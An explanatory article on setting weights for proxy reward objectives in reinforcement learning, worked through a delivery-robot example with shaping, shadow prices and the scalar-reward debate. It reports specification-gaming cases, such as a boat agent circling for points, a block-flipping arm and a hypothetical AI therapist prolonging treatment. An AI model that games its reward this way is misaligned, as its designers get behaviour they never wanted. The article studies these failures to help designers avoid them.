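# Choosing the weights of proxy objectives for AI systems without trial and error

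## Proxy objectives, weights and three ways of setting them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by acting and receiving a number after each action. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. The agent adjusts its behaviour to make their total as large as it can. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation the agent can meet.

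The true objective is the standard by which a system's designer judges the outcome, and often nobody can turn it into a number at every step. A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the example of a recommender system whose engineers might want to serve users' well-being but use clicks or watch-time instead, because well-being is hard to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for chatbots, separating what developers actually want from an answer, which no one observes directly, from the proxy reward they build from human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks.

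Most tasks call for several proxies at once. The usual way to combine them is to multiply each by a number and add up the results, and that number is the proxy's weight. (The word has a second meaning in machine learning, the internal parameters of a neural network, which is not the one intended here.)

For example, a company might want its delivery robot, which carries ten parcels on each run, to provide a profitable service whose customers come back. No sensor can measure that directly, so the engineers reward three things they can measure: average speed in metres per minute, the number of parcels that arrive intact, and the percentage of battery charge left at the end of the run.

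score = (speed weight × speed) + (parcel weight × intact parcels) + (battery weight × charge left)

Suppose the robot could learn either of two policies.

| Policy | Speed (metres per minute) | Intact parcels | Charge left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut over cobbles | 90 | 8 | 40 |
| Detour on smooth pavement | 60 | 10 | 50 |

With weights of 1, 5 and 1, the cobbles score 90 + 40 + 40 = 170 and the pavement scores 60 + 50 + 50 = 160, so an agent that learns well will take the cobbles.

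Now suppose an engineer switches the speed reading to kilometres per minute and leaves the weights alone. The speeds become 0.09 and 0.06, the scores become 80.09 and 100.06, and the robot takes the pavement, although nobody's preferences have changed. To restore the old behaviour, the engineer has to raise the speed weight from 1 to 1,000. A weight of 5 on parcels therefore has meaning only relative to the other weights and the units of everything in the sum.

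Doubling all three weights, however, doesn't change the choice. The original scores become 340 and 320, so the cobbles still win. Only the ratios between weights matter, and a ratio works as an exchange rate. At 5 to 1, one more intact parcel counts for as much as five more metres per minute. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the general rule that rescaling the reward by a positive factor or shifting it by a constant doesn't change preferences among policies. The size of the rewards may still affect whether a particular learning algorithm finds the best-scoring policy. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) speculate in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that large rewards together with a high learning rate could keep an algorithm from converging within its training time.

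### Misweighting and omission

Suppose the company, if asked, would say that an intact parcel is worth twenty metres per minute rather than five. With that weight, the pavement scores 310 and the cobbles 290, so the robot has learned the worse policy. The engineers included the right objectives but gave them the wrong weights, which is called misweighting. Pan and colleagues define it in nearly those terms and give an example from traffic control. If the true objective combines commute time with acceleration (a source of carbon emissions), a designer who sets the weight on acceleration too low penalises emissions too little.

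Omitting a quantity from the formula is different from giving it the wrong weight. The robot's formula has no term for pedestrians who have to jump out of the way, so sparing them adds nothing to its score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) repeats a point from earlier safety research, that leaving an attribute out amounts to indifference about it. An omission is arithmetically a misweighting with the weight at zero, but an engineer can't repair it by changing numbers already in the formula, because somebody must first notice the missing quantity and find a way to measure it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, makes the same distinction between a proxy that covers only some of the relevant features and one that covers them all but adds them up unweighted because nobody knows the weights.

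Adjusting the weights in a reward cannot make up for a missing term. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over. The reward lacked two conditions, that the red block's top face stay above its bottom face and that the red block line up with the blue one, and no weight on height could supply them.

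A designer can also choose the wrong measure. Pan and colleagues treat this as a separate type of error, as when a designer uses average vehicle speed instead of average commute time. The delivery robot's objective has this defect to a small degree, since the robot would get the full score for speed by circling a block at 90 metres per minute.

### Value weights and instrumental weights

Leaving aside the price of electricity, the company cares about battery charge only because a robot that runs flat halfway up a hill does not finish its deliveries. It wants intact parcels for their own sake. So although both weights are in the same sum, the weight on charge should reflect how much charge helps the robot finish its deliveries, while the weight on intact parcels should reflect how much the company values them.

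A value weight expresses how much the designer values an outcome. For example, it can reflect how much delay the company would accept to save one parcel, which depends on the company's preferences and can't be determined from facts about cobbles or batteries. An instrumental weight rewards a step because it helps towards an outcome. Once the company has said what a completed run is worth, the instrumental weight on charge depends on how much ten more points of charge raise the chance of completing the next run, given the hills, the temperature and the state of the battery. The same quantity can carry both kinds of weight. Charge also has a small value weight because electricity costs money.

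Knox and colleagues describe this as a distinction between true attributes of a task and shaping attributes. As a test, they note that a designer can gain overall by trading one true attribute for another, but can lose overall by accumulating a shaping attribute, because it has no value in itself. They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and were confident that 13 included shaping. Designers had rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, for not changing lanes, and even for steering straight at all times. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 publications closely, and none explicitly described which rewards were shaping and which were true.

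Textbooks advise against this, and Knox and colleagues summarize the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Designers depart from it because, as Booth and colleagues explain, a reward that matches the true objective exactly is often sparse, say 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and an agent that almost never succeeds by accident has little to learn from. Reward shaping adds extra reward along the way to give the agent more to learn from.

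An agent rewarded for an intermediate step may pursue that step instead of the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the agent to finish quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks.

Marklund and colleagues reduce the problem to an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where its reward is 0. From there it can reach a waypoint, where its reward is −1, and then either stay or go on to a goal, where its reward is large. After the goal, it returns to the common state for a long wait. Suppose the designer's proxy treats the waypoint as good in itself and gives it a twentieth of the goal's reward. If, for example, the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 21 in proxy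 reward, or roughly 0.2 per step. Staying at the waypoint earns 1 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can get.

The waypoint reward does so much harm because the wait is long and the agent can linger at the waypoint. With a short wait, the same reward would do no harm. So a designer cannot judge an instrumental weight by how important the step feels.

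People's choices do not distinguish the two kinds of weight either. In another example from Marklund and colleagues, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she enjoys them, it will serve her more vegetables when it should have looked for healthier ice cream.

### Derivation, calibration and tuning

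Derivation means working out the weights from a description of the task and its environment, before any agent has learned from them. One way to derive value weights is to express every outcome in the same unit, such as money. Suppose a broken parcel costs the company 30 euros in refunds and lost business, each extra metre per minute brings in 40 cents per run, and a full charge costs 50 cents. The weights are then prices in euros: 0.40 for each extra metre per minute, 30 for a broken parcel, and 0.005 for a percentage point of charge. The instrumental part of the battery weight would have to come from a model of the routes.

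Knox and colleagues propose this for self-driving cars, and they were surprised at how many non-financial outcomes already have a price. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life (the figure that agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death) at $11.6 million in 2020. Other outcomes are harder to price. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost with police and courts, and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them.

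Calculation can also expose bad weights set by other means. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for driving and, without training a car, calculated how each would score a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. One of the nine came from a racing game, where a crash matters less.

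Calibration means trying candidate weights on a stand-in, either a simulation or a smaller system, and then using the result in the real one. Simulators exist for tasks where a bad trial would hurt people. Pan and colleagues used one that models an epidemic with population data from Austin, Texas, and another that models the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes. In each, they trained agents on a proxy and then scored them by the true objective. The main risk of calibration is that a result from the stand-in won't hold in the real system. In Pan and colleagues' simulation of a highway merge, the designers had rewarded average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car into traffic, but larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp so that traffic on the highway never slowed down. The fault was in the choice of measure, not in a weight, but anyone who had checked the reward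 only on small networks would have missed it.

Tuning means setting the weights on the system itself. The designer trains the agent, watches what it does, adjusts the weights and trains it again. Most designers appear to work this way. All eight groups of authors who described their process to Knox and colleagues had done some version of it, and 92% of the 24 expert practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had used trial and error for their latest reward function. Language models are now used to tune rewards too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods and describes how one of them handled a button-pressing task. The language model wrote eight reward functions and then revised the best one, which had produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time. The worst had produced a policy that never succeeded. Most rewards written this way are weighted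 sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. The benchmark tasks are simulated, so if an engineer meant to move the policy to a physical robot, the same process would count as calibration.

Derivation still needs data. The company can send a cart of test parcels over the cobbles and count the breakages, log the power drain on each hill, and ask customers what a faster delivery is worth to them. Some of this work may take months, but it is not trial and error on the agent, because no agent has yet learned anything from the weights. In trial and error, the designer changes the reward in response to what a trained agent did. Knox and colleagues accept such changes when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when the designer has learned something about what they want by observing the agent's behaviour. Otherwise, they argue, changing the reward alters the problem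 to suit one candidate solution.

People disagree about whether derivation alone could set the weights. One view is that it could, because the weights follow from what the designer values and how the environment works, and trial and error only makes up for a poor description of either. The opposite view is that only trial and error can find the right weights, because they depend on details no description captures, such as how a particular agent learns. On this view, designers should follow the example of natural selection, which set the strength of hunger and fear in animals over many generations. The dispute matters more when a wrong weight would do more harm.

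The remaining answer is that weights can be only partly derived. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the true objective, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their agent infers what the designer probably wanted and acts cautiously where that inference is uncertain. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) tests a related approach in which people write a separate reward for each environment instead of searching for a single set of weights that works in all of them.

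## How weights decide between competing objectives

Weights that work in one environment can fail in another. The weights set the rate at which an agent will give up one objective for another, but the environment determines which trade-offs are possible.

### The slope of the trade-off curve

Suppose the delivery robot can choose from a continuous range of driving styles instead of two routes. Let x be its speed and y the smoothness of its ride, each on a scale where 1 is the best the robot can manage. Some styles are wasteful. For example, a robot that often brakes hard when it doesn't need to is both slower and rougher than it has to be. If we remove every style that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the other, the outcomes of the remaining styles form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. Anywhere on this curve, the robot can gain speed only by losing smoothness.

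The designer scores each outcome as w₁x + w₂y, where x and y are its values on the two objectives. Outcomes with equal scores lie on a straight line with a slope of −w₁/w₂, and higher scores lie on parallel lines farther out. An agent that maximises the score ends up where the outermost of these lines still touches the set of attainable outcomes. If the boundary of that set is smooth at that point, it has the same slope as the line. If the slopes differed, the agent could move slightly along the boundary and gain more on one objective, after weighting, than it lost on the other.

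For example, suppose the robot can attain any outcome, with x and y at least zero, that satisfies

x²/a² + y²/b² ≤ 1

The trade-off curve is then a quarter of an ellipse, where a is the robot's top speed and b is its smoothest possible ride. The slope of the curve at any point is −(b²x)/(a²y). Setting this equal to −w₁/w₂ gives

x/y = (w₁a²)/(w₂b²)

With a and b both 1 and equal weights, the robot settles at about 0.71 for speed and 0.71 for smoothness. Suppose the company then fits a motor that doubles the top speed, so a is 2. With the same weights, speed rises to 1.79 and smoothness falls to 0.45, so the ratio of speed to smoothness goes from 1 to 4. One factor of two comes from the motor itself, since the same driving style now produces twice the speed. The other comes from a change of style, because the robot now gains twice as much speed for each bit of smoothness it gives up.

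Whether the rougher ride is a mistake depends on why the weights were equal. If they were value weights, and the company would trade a unit of smoothness for a unit of speed, the robot is right to go faster now that gaining speed sacrifices less smoothness. But if an engineer chose equal weights because they gave a pleasant balance on the old robot, the rougher ride is a mistake. To restore that balance, the engineer must cut the speed weight to a quarter of the smoothness weight, which puts speed and smoothness both at about 0.89.

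When an agent has only a few options, the trade-off curve has corners, and a range of weights leads to the same choice. Take the robot's original two routes, with weights of 1 on both speed and battery charge. The robot takes the cobbles if the weight on parcels is below 10 and the pavement if it is above 10. Raising that weight from 9 to 11 therefore changes the route, but raising it from 11 to 1,000 has no effect.

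### Shadow prices

Designers often find it easier to state a limit than a weight. The company may know that parcels start to break when smoothness falls below 0.8, without knowing how much speed it should give up for more smoothness. It then has to maximise x subject to y ≥ 0.8. On the old robot, with a and b equal to 1, the best attainable speed is 0.6, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

Now suppose the agent has no limit to obey and maximises x + λy. The designer wants the λ that leads it to the same point. By the ratio formula, x/y = 1/λ, so λ = y/x = 0.8/0.6 = 4/3.

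The same number, 4/3, is the rate at which the best speed rises as the company lowers the limit. Lowering the limit from 0.80 to 0.79 raises the best speed from 0.600 to about 0.613, a gain of about 4/3 times the 0.01 reduction. This rate is the limit's shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier.

The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove that the two numbers agree in general, under smoothness conditions. In the robot's case, call the limit m and write the expression x + λ(y − m). At the best policy y equals m, so the bracket is zero and the expression equals the best attainable speed. If m changes slightly, the best policy shifts too, but this makes almost no difference to the expression because the policy was already maximising it. Only the direct effect of m remains, which is a loss of λ for each unit the limit rises. The notes explain the name through economics, where the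 shadow price is what a firm with a fixed stock of raw material would pay for one more unit.

A limit that makes no difference has a shadow price of zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives this as a general condition called complementary slackness. If the robot comes home every evening with plenty of charge, a rule against letting the battery fall below 5% has a shadow price of zero. Electricity bills aside, any positive weight on charge would then slow the robot down for no benefit. On a freezing day, when the battery barely lasts, the same rule has a positive shadow price.

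The trade-off rate is also accurate only for small changes. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, in well-behaved problems, it underestimates the loss from tightening a limit and overestimates the gain from loosening it. For example, raising the robot's minimum smoothness from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces its speed by 0.16, while a trade-off rate of 4/3 predicts a reduction of 0.13.

The new motor also changes the shadow price. With a equal to 2, the best speed at a smoothness of 0.8 is 1.2, and the price is 8/3 instead of 4/3. If the designer keeps the old weight, smoothness drops to about 0.55, far below the limit. To find the right weight, the designer has to solve the problem as well as know the limit. That took a line of algebra here because the trade-off curve has a formula. Without a formula, the designer can train agents at different weights until an agent meets the limit, or use an algorithm that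 adjusts the weight during training.

### Outcomes that no weights select

So far the trade-off curve has bulged outward. Suppose instead that the robot has one afternoon to serve two customers on opposite sides of town. It can deliver all of Ana's order, all of Ben's, or 40% of each, because serving both wastes time crossing town. The outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are on the trade-off curve, since switching from any one to another makes one customer worse off.

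With weights w₁ and w₂, the outcomes score w₁, w₂ and 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The larger weight is at least half the sum of the two, so the split order always loses unless both weights are zero. If the robot could deliver 60% of each order instead of 40%, the split would win for any ratio of weights between 2/3 and 3/2. The 60% split lies above the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which passes through (0.5, 0.5), while the 40% split lies below it, where the curve bends inward. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper in which the same problem arises, explains that a straight line of equal scores cannot be tangent to a part of the curve that bends inward.

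If the robot tosses a coin each afternoon and serves only the winner, each customer gets half of their orders on average, which is more than the 40% they get from the split. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the company cares about the average or about each afternoon. If Ben's order contains his insulin, each afternoon matters, because he goes without it whenever he loses the toss. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes the two formally. It defines the return of a run as a random list of totals, one for each objective, and the value of a policy as the expectation of that list.

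Even a company that wants the coin toss can't get it reliably from a weighted sum. With equal weights, always serving Ana scores the same as tossing the coin, so the agent may never visit Ben. The same problem creates an exception to the rule that the right shadow price makes an agent respect a limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a simple example using a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first carries a penalty of 1 and the second carries none, but the agent must take the first at least half the time. The best policy takes it exactly half the time, and the shadow price of the requirement is 1. If that price is used as the weight, the first action earns a reward of 1, which cancels the penalty. Every policy then scores zero, and the agent has no reason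 to prefer the best one. With a slightly smaller weight the agent never takes the first action, and with a slightly larger one it always does.

Designers who can't name their weights often try a range of them and choose among the results. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) examined why this gives a poor picture of the trade-off curve. It skips the dents, and even on a curve without dents, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes, as the robot with the new motor shows.

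| Speed weight | Smoothness weight | Speed | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first step in the weights adds 1.11 to the speed and the last adds 0.03. The steps are uneven because a weight ratio selects the point where the trade-off curve has a particular slope. Where the curve is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes over a long stretch, so a small change in the weights moves the outcome a long way. On a perfectly straight curve, the agent jumps from one end to the other at a single ratio. Das and Dennis later proved that a different method, which they developed, gives evenly spread outcomes from evenly spread settings, whatever the relative scales of the objectives.

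Weighted sums also miss solutions when agents learn by trial and error. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning in small simulated environments. Even with 11 different settings, weighted sums missed solutions in the dents in the trade-off curve. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks the objectives separately instead of adding them up, found most of the curve. But recording every worthwhile trade-off is much easier in a small environment than in a large one, so the result does not show that the method would work for a real robot.

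### Non-linear rules

A designer can reach the dents by replacing the sum with another formula. The Chebyshev rule starts from an ideal point, the best value of each objective on its own, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it. For Ana and Ben, the ideal point is (1, 1). With equal weights, serving only one customer has a largest shortfall of 1 and the 40% split has a largest shortfall of 0.6, so the rule picks the split. Multiplying the objectives also picks the split, which scores 0.16 while the other options score 0. A product's lines of equal score are curved, so they reach into shallow dents but not into every deep one.

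With a non-linear rule, the designer must decide whether to apply it to each afternoon or to the averages. Applying the Chebyshev rule to each afternoon ranks the 40% split above the coin toss, because every coin toss leaves somebody with nothing. Applying it to the averages ranks the coin toss higher, because its shortfall is then only 0.5. A weighted sum gives the same result either way.

These rules also have their own settings to choose. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which presents a set of resource-allocation test problems, found that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule was the most robust method when the trade-off curve had severe dents. But the rule needs an ideal point, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance, so the experimenters used a running estimate. They also had to choose how much smoothing to apply. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026)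 describes how several non-linear rules that could in theory reach the dents failed in training. One variant made the learning signal so noisy that the algorithm's usual safeguard against oversized updates could not control it.

### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a single number, called a scalar reward, in a rich environment could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. They argued that a scalar reward can represent several objectives as a weighted combination. They treated multi-objective learning, which keeps a separate number for each objective, as a specialised problem whose solutions do not usually generalise.

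Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, though nobody gave it weights for them. This is good evidence that a capable learner can work out instrumental weights for itself. It is weaker evidence about value weights, because a game of Go has only one outcome that counts. A company that wants both fast delivery and intact parcels has no equivalent to winning until someone decides how much speed is worth relative to intact parcels.

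Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied to Silver and colleagues that scalar rewards are the special case, not lists of rewards. A scalar is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists can handle scalars, but a method that handles only scalars can't handle longer lists. They also pointed out that no linear weighting gives an outcome in a dent the highest score. That is true, but it is a limitation of weighted sums, not of scalar rewards in general. At the end of the afternoon, the company could give the robot a single number as its reward, equal to the smaller of the two customers' shares, and the 40% split would earn the most. The robot would have to keep track of what it had delivered so far, but that can be part of the situation it observes.

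Vamplew and colleagues' argument is stronger for strict priorities. Suppose the company wants the robot to minimise the risk of injuring anyone and to consider speed only when two policies are equally safe. They note that no scalar can represent this ordering. However large the weight on injuries, a large enough gain in speed will outweigh a small enough reduction in risk.

A weight can sometimes approximate a strict priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and rewards them for the quality of their answer plus 0.25 times their progress in finding relevant material. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, so the bonus can never exceed 0.25, and a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. This follows from the ranges alone, without training anything. However, an answer that is worse by 0.1 can still score higher overall if its bonus is more than 0.1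 larger. The paper compares several weights on thousands of saved runs to measure how often the bonus reverses a ranking.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues have since set out the conditions under which a scalar reward can capture every goal. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises the result, a reward that depends only on the current step can represent someone's preferences among policies if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns delay.

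The continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A company violates this axiom if it would accept no risk of injury, however small, for a faster delivery. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a simple condition under which such preferences need a reward with two entries, ranked by priority. They also show that the best policies under such a reward keep many of the convenient properties they have under a scalar reward.

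Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged. A company violates this axiom if it doesn't mind whether Ana or Ben gets the delivery but prefers a coin toss to either because it is fair. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that scalar reward reaches its limit when goals violate independence. According to the paper, a scalar reward can still represent an animal's many drives, such as hunger and thirst, because a fixed formula can combine them. If their weights vary with circumstances, the circumstances can become part of the state. Scalar reward has difficulty with goals that include a limit, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set level. The best policy may then be to forage at random half the time, but maximising a scalar never requires an agent to randomise.

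*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) examines these limits for goals that depend on how an agent divides its time among situations, including goals with a budget. It shows that reward functions that stay the same over time cannot express all of these goals. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

The dispute also has a practical side that does not depend on the axioms. Vamplew and colleagues expect designers to misjudge their weights and societies' preferences to change, so they prefer an agent that learns about each objective separately. It would compute a set of policies suited to different preferences, and a person would pick one, review the results and pick again if necessary. With the faster motor, that person could see how rough the ride would become before choosing a policy. Separate rewards don't help with omission,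 however, because designers can leave pedestrians out of a list of objectives as easily as out of a weighted sum.

*LEMUR* (2026) observes that research on multi-objective learning mostly assumes a correct reward is already available for each objective. The usual way of training on human preferences makes those rewards harder to obtain, because it compresses people's comparisons into one number and can blur the criteria behind them. *LEMUR* instead collects separate feedback for each objective and learns that objective's reward from it.

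## Weights that can be calculated from a description of the task

A designer who knows the trade-off curve can calculate a weight, as the company did with its limit on smoothness. Most tasks come without a formula for the curve, but other kinds of knowledge let a designer calculate a weight, or prove that its size doesn't matter, before training any agent.

### Shaping rewards whose weight does not matter

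Shaping rewards can lead an agent to collect them instead of finishing the task, as the boat-racing agent did. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

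F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step of delay and as 8.1 after two.

Suppose the potential is 0 at the depot, 5 at the bridge, 10 at the customer's gate and 0 after the handover, which ends the run. Driving to the bridge earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and driving on to the gate earns 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. The handover earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, on top of the true reward for delivering. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0.

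Every other route gives the same total, because the potentials cancel along the way. Over n steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the terms in later brackets cancel in the same way. The last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero if the run ends in a state with a potential of zero, and it shrinks towards zero if the run never ends. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. A robot that shuttles between the depot and the bridge gains 4.5 on the way out and loses 5 on the way back, but the loss is discounted to 4.5 because it comes a step later.

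With a weight of k, F changes every policy's total by the same amount, −kΦ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies is the same whether k is 1 or 1,000. The designer doesn't have to find the right weight, because the best policy is the same at any weight.

The weight can still affect how fast the agent learns. Many agents learn by keeping an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with this extra reward makes the same updates as an agent without it whose estimates start out at the potentials. The shaping is therefore a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. A good guess speeds up learning, but with a weight of 1,000, the guess for the gate is 10,000 in a task where a delivery might be worth 20, and the agent needs a lot of experience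 to correct it. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which an agent with limited memory or training time may never reach.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. Marklund and colleagues describe one from 1998, in which researchers rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to ride around the goal at varying distances, collecting the reward each time it moved closer. If the reward had come from a potential, the agent would have lost as much by moving away as it gained by moving back.

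*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling can make the best policy worse in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

### Reward confused with value

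The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it acts as well as possible. For a delivery robot, being at the gate has a high value because a delivery usually follows, even though being there is not useful in itself.

The ideal potential Φ is the exact value of each state. With this potential, the true reward plus F averages zero for the best action in each state and is negative for every worse one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In practice, the designer has to estimate the value. Using the value itself as the reward, rather than the change in value from one state to the next, can be disastrous.

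Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, in which an agent stops at a waypoint, makes it possible to calculate when this happens. Suppose the agent is the delivery robot, the common state is the depot, the waypoint is the gate and the goal is the handover. The handover is worth 20, and each step at the gate costs 1 because the robot blocks the pavement. At the depot, an order comes in with probability ε at each step. Their proof shows that if the gate's reward is higher than the depot's, the robot will stay at the gate for good whenever

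gate reward > (depot reward + ε × handover reward) / (1 + ε)

If orders take 100 steps to arrive on average, ε is 0.01. With a depot reward of 0, the limit is 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. If orders take 10 steps, the limit is about 1.82. A gate reward of 1 therefore works when orders take 10 steps on average, but when they take 100, the robot drives to the first gate, collects the reward at every step and never delivers the parcel.

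A potential of 1 at the gate and 0 elsewhere avoids this. Without discounting, the robot gains 1 when it arrives and loses 1 when it moves on, but gains nothing by staying. Each step at the gate still carries a penalty of 1, so the robot makes the delivery.

Even a small mistake can stop the robot's deliveries. Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that gives the true reward a weight of 1 − β and the value a weight of β. With a wait of 100 steps, a β of about 0.06 is enough to do this. They prove that in their example, any fixed β above zero has the same effect if the wait is long enough and the goal's reward is large enough.

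They have no theorem for environments in general, but they identify two warning signs that a designer can look for before training. One is a state with a high reward that the agent can't visit often. The other is a state that is valuable as a step towards something else, has a reward well below average and is easy to visit or stay in. Their example is an imaginary AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The therapist gets a reward whenever a patient goes a minute without washing, which is a sensible first step. But a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist gets the most reward by arranging one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

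Rewards learned from people's choices are prone to the same error. Suppose someone compares two short clips and picks the one that ends at the gate, because a delivery will probably follow. The usual learning method assumes that the choice depends only on rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method can learn the value of each state, up to a constant, instead of its reward. With a wait of 100 steps, a robot trained on such a reward would stay at the gate even if the handover were worth only slightly more than 1.

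Something like this happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a reward learned from people's preferences climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### Payment for an imperfect measure

Economists study a related problem, in which a company often has to pay employees for something it can measure instead of what it wants. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) analyses such payments with a model in which a worker has several tasks. In a simple version of the model without risk, a formula gives the best weight.

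Suppose the delivery company employs a packer, who puts effort a₁ into working fast and a₂ into working carefully. The company gains f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, or f·a for short. It can't observe this gain, so it pays a fixed wage plus b for each unit of a measure it can observe, g·a, such as the number of parcels packed. The effort costs the packer (a₁² + a₂²)/2, or |a|²/2 for short.

The packer chooses the effort a that maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2. As speed increases, the first term rises at rate bg₁ and the second at rate a₁, so the packer increases speed until a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, so a = bg.

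The company has to pay enough in total to make the job worth the effort, so it bears the cost of effort through the fixed wage. Its net gain is

f·a − |a|²/2 = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

This is largest when an increase in b no longer changes it, which happens when f·g − b|g|² = 0. The best weight is therefore

b = f·g / |g|²

Suppose speed and care are worth the same to the company, so f = (1, 1), but the measure responds twice as strongly to speed as to care, so g = (2, 1). Then f·g is 3 and |g|² is 5, which gives b = 0.6. The packer puts 1.2 into speed and 0.6 into care, and the company's net gain is 0.9. With b = 1, the packer would overwork and the net gain would fall to 0.5, and with b = 1.2 it would fall to zero.

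If the company could pay for what it really wants, the packer would put 1 into each task and the net gain would be 1. No value of b achieves this, because b changes how hard the packer works but not the two-to-one split between speed and care. If the measure were g = (1, −1), so that care lowered the count as much as speed raised it, the best weight would be zero, no matter how accurately the company counted parcels.

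A second measure can fix the split. Suppose an inspector scores each packer's care, which gives a measure of (0, 1). Weighting the parcel count and the inspector's score by 0.5 each gives 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is exactly what the company values. With several measures, the designer chooses the weights that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to f, using the same calculation as fitting a line by least squares.

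If the measure is noisy, the packer's pay depends partly on luck. A packer who dislikes risk will want compensation for this, so the best weight is lower. An AI agent draws no wage and needs no such compensation. The formula applies to an agent only if something takes the place of the packer's effort, for example if each extra bit of speed is harder to achieve than the last. The designer also has to know how large that difficulty is. If care took the packer twice as much effort, the best weight on the parcel count alone would be 0.56.

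### A reward built from acceptable behaviour

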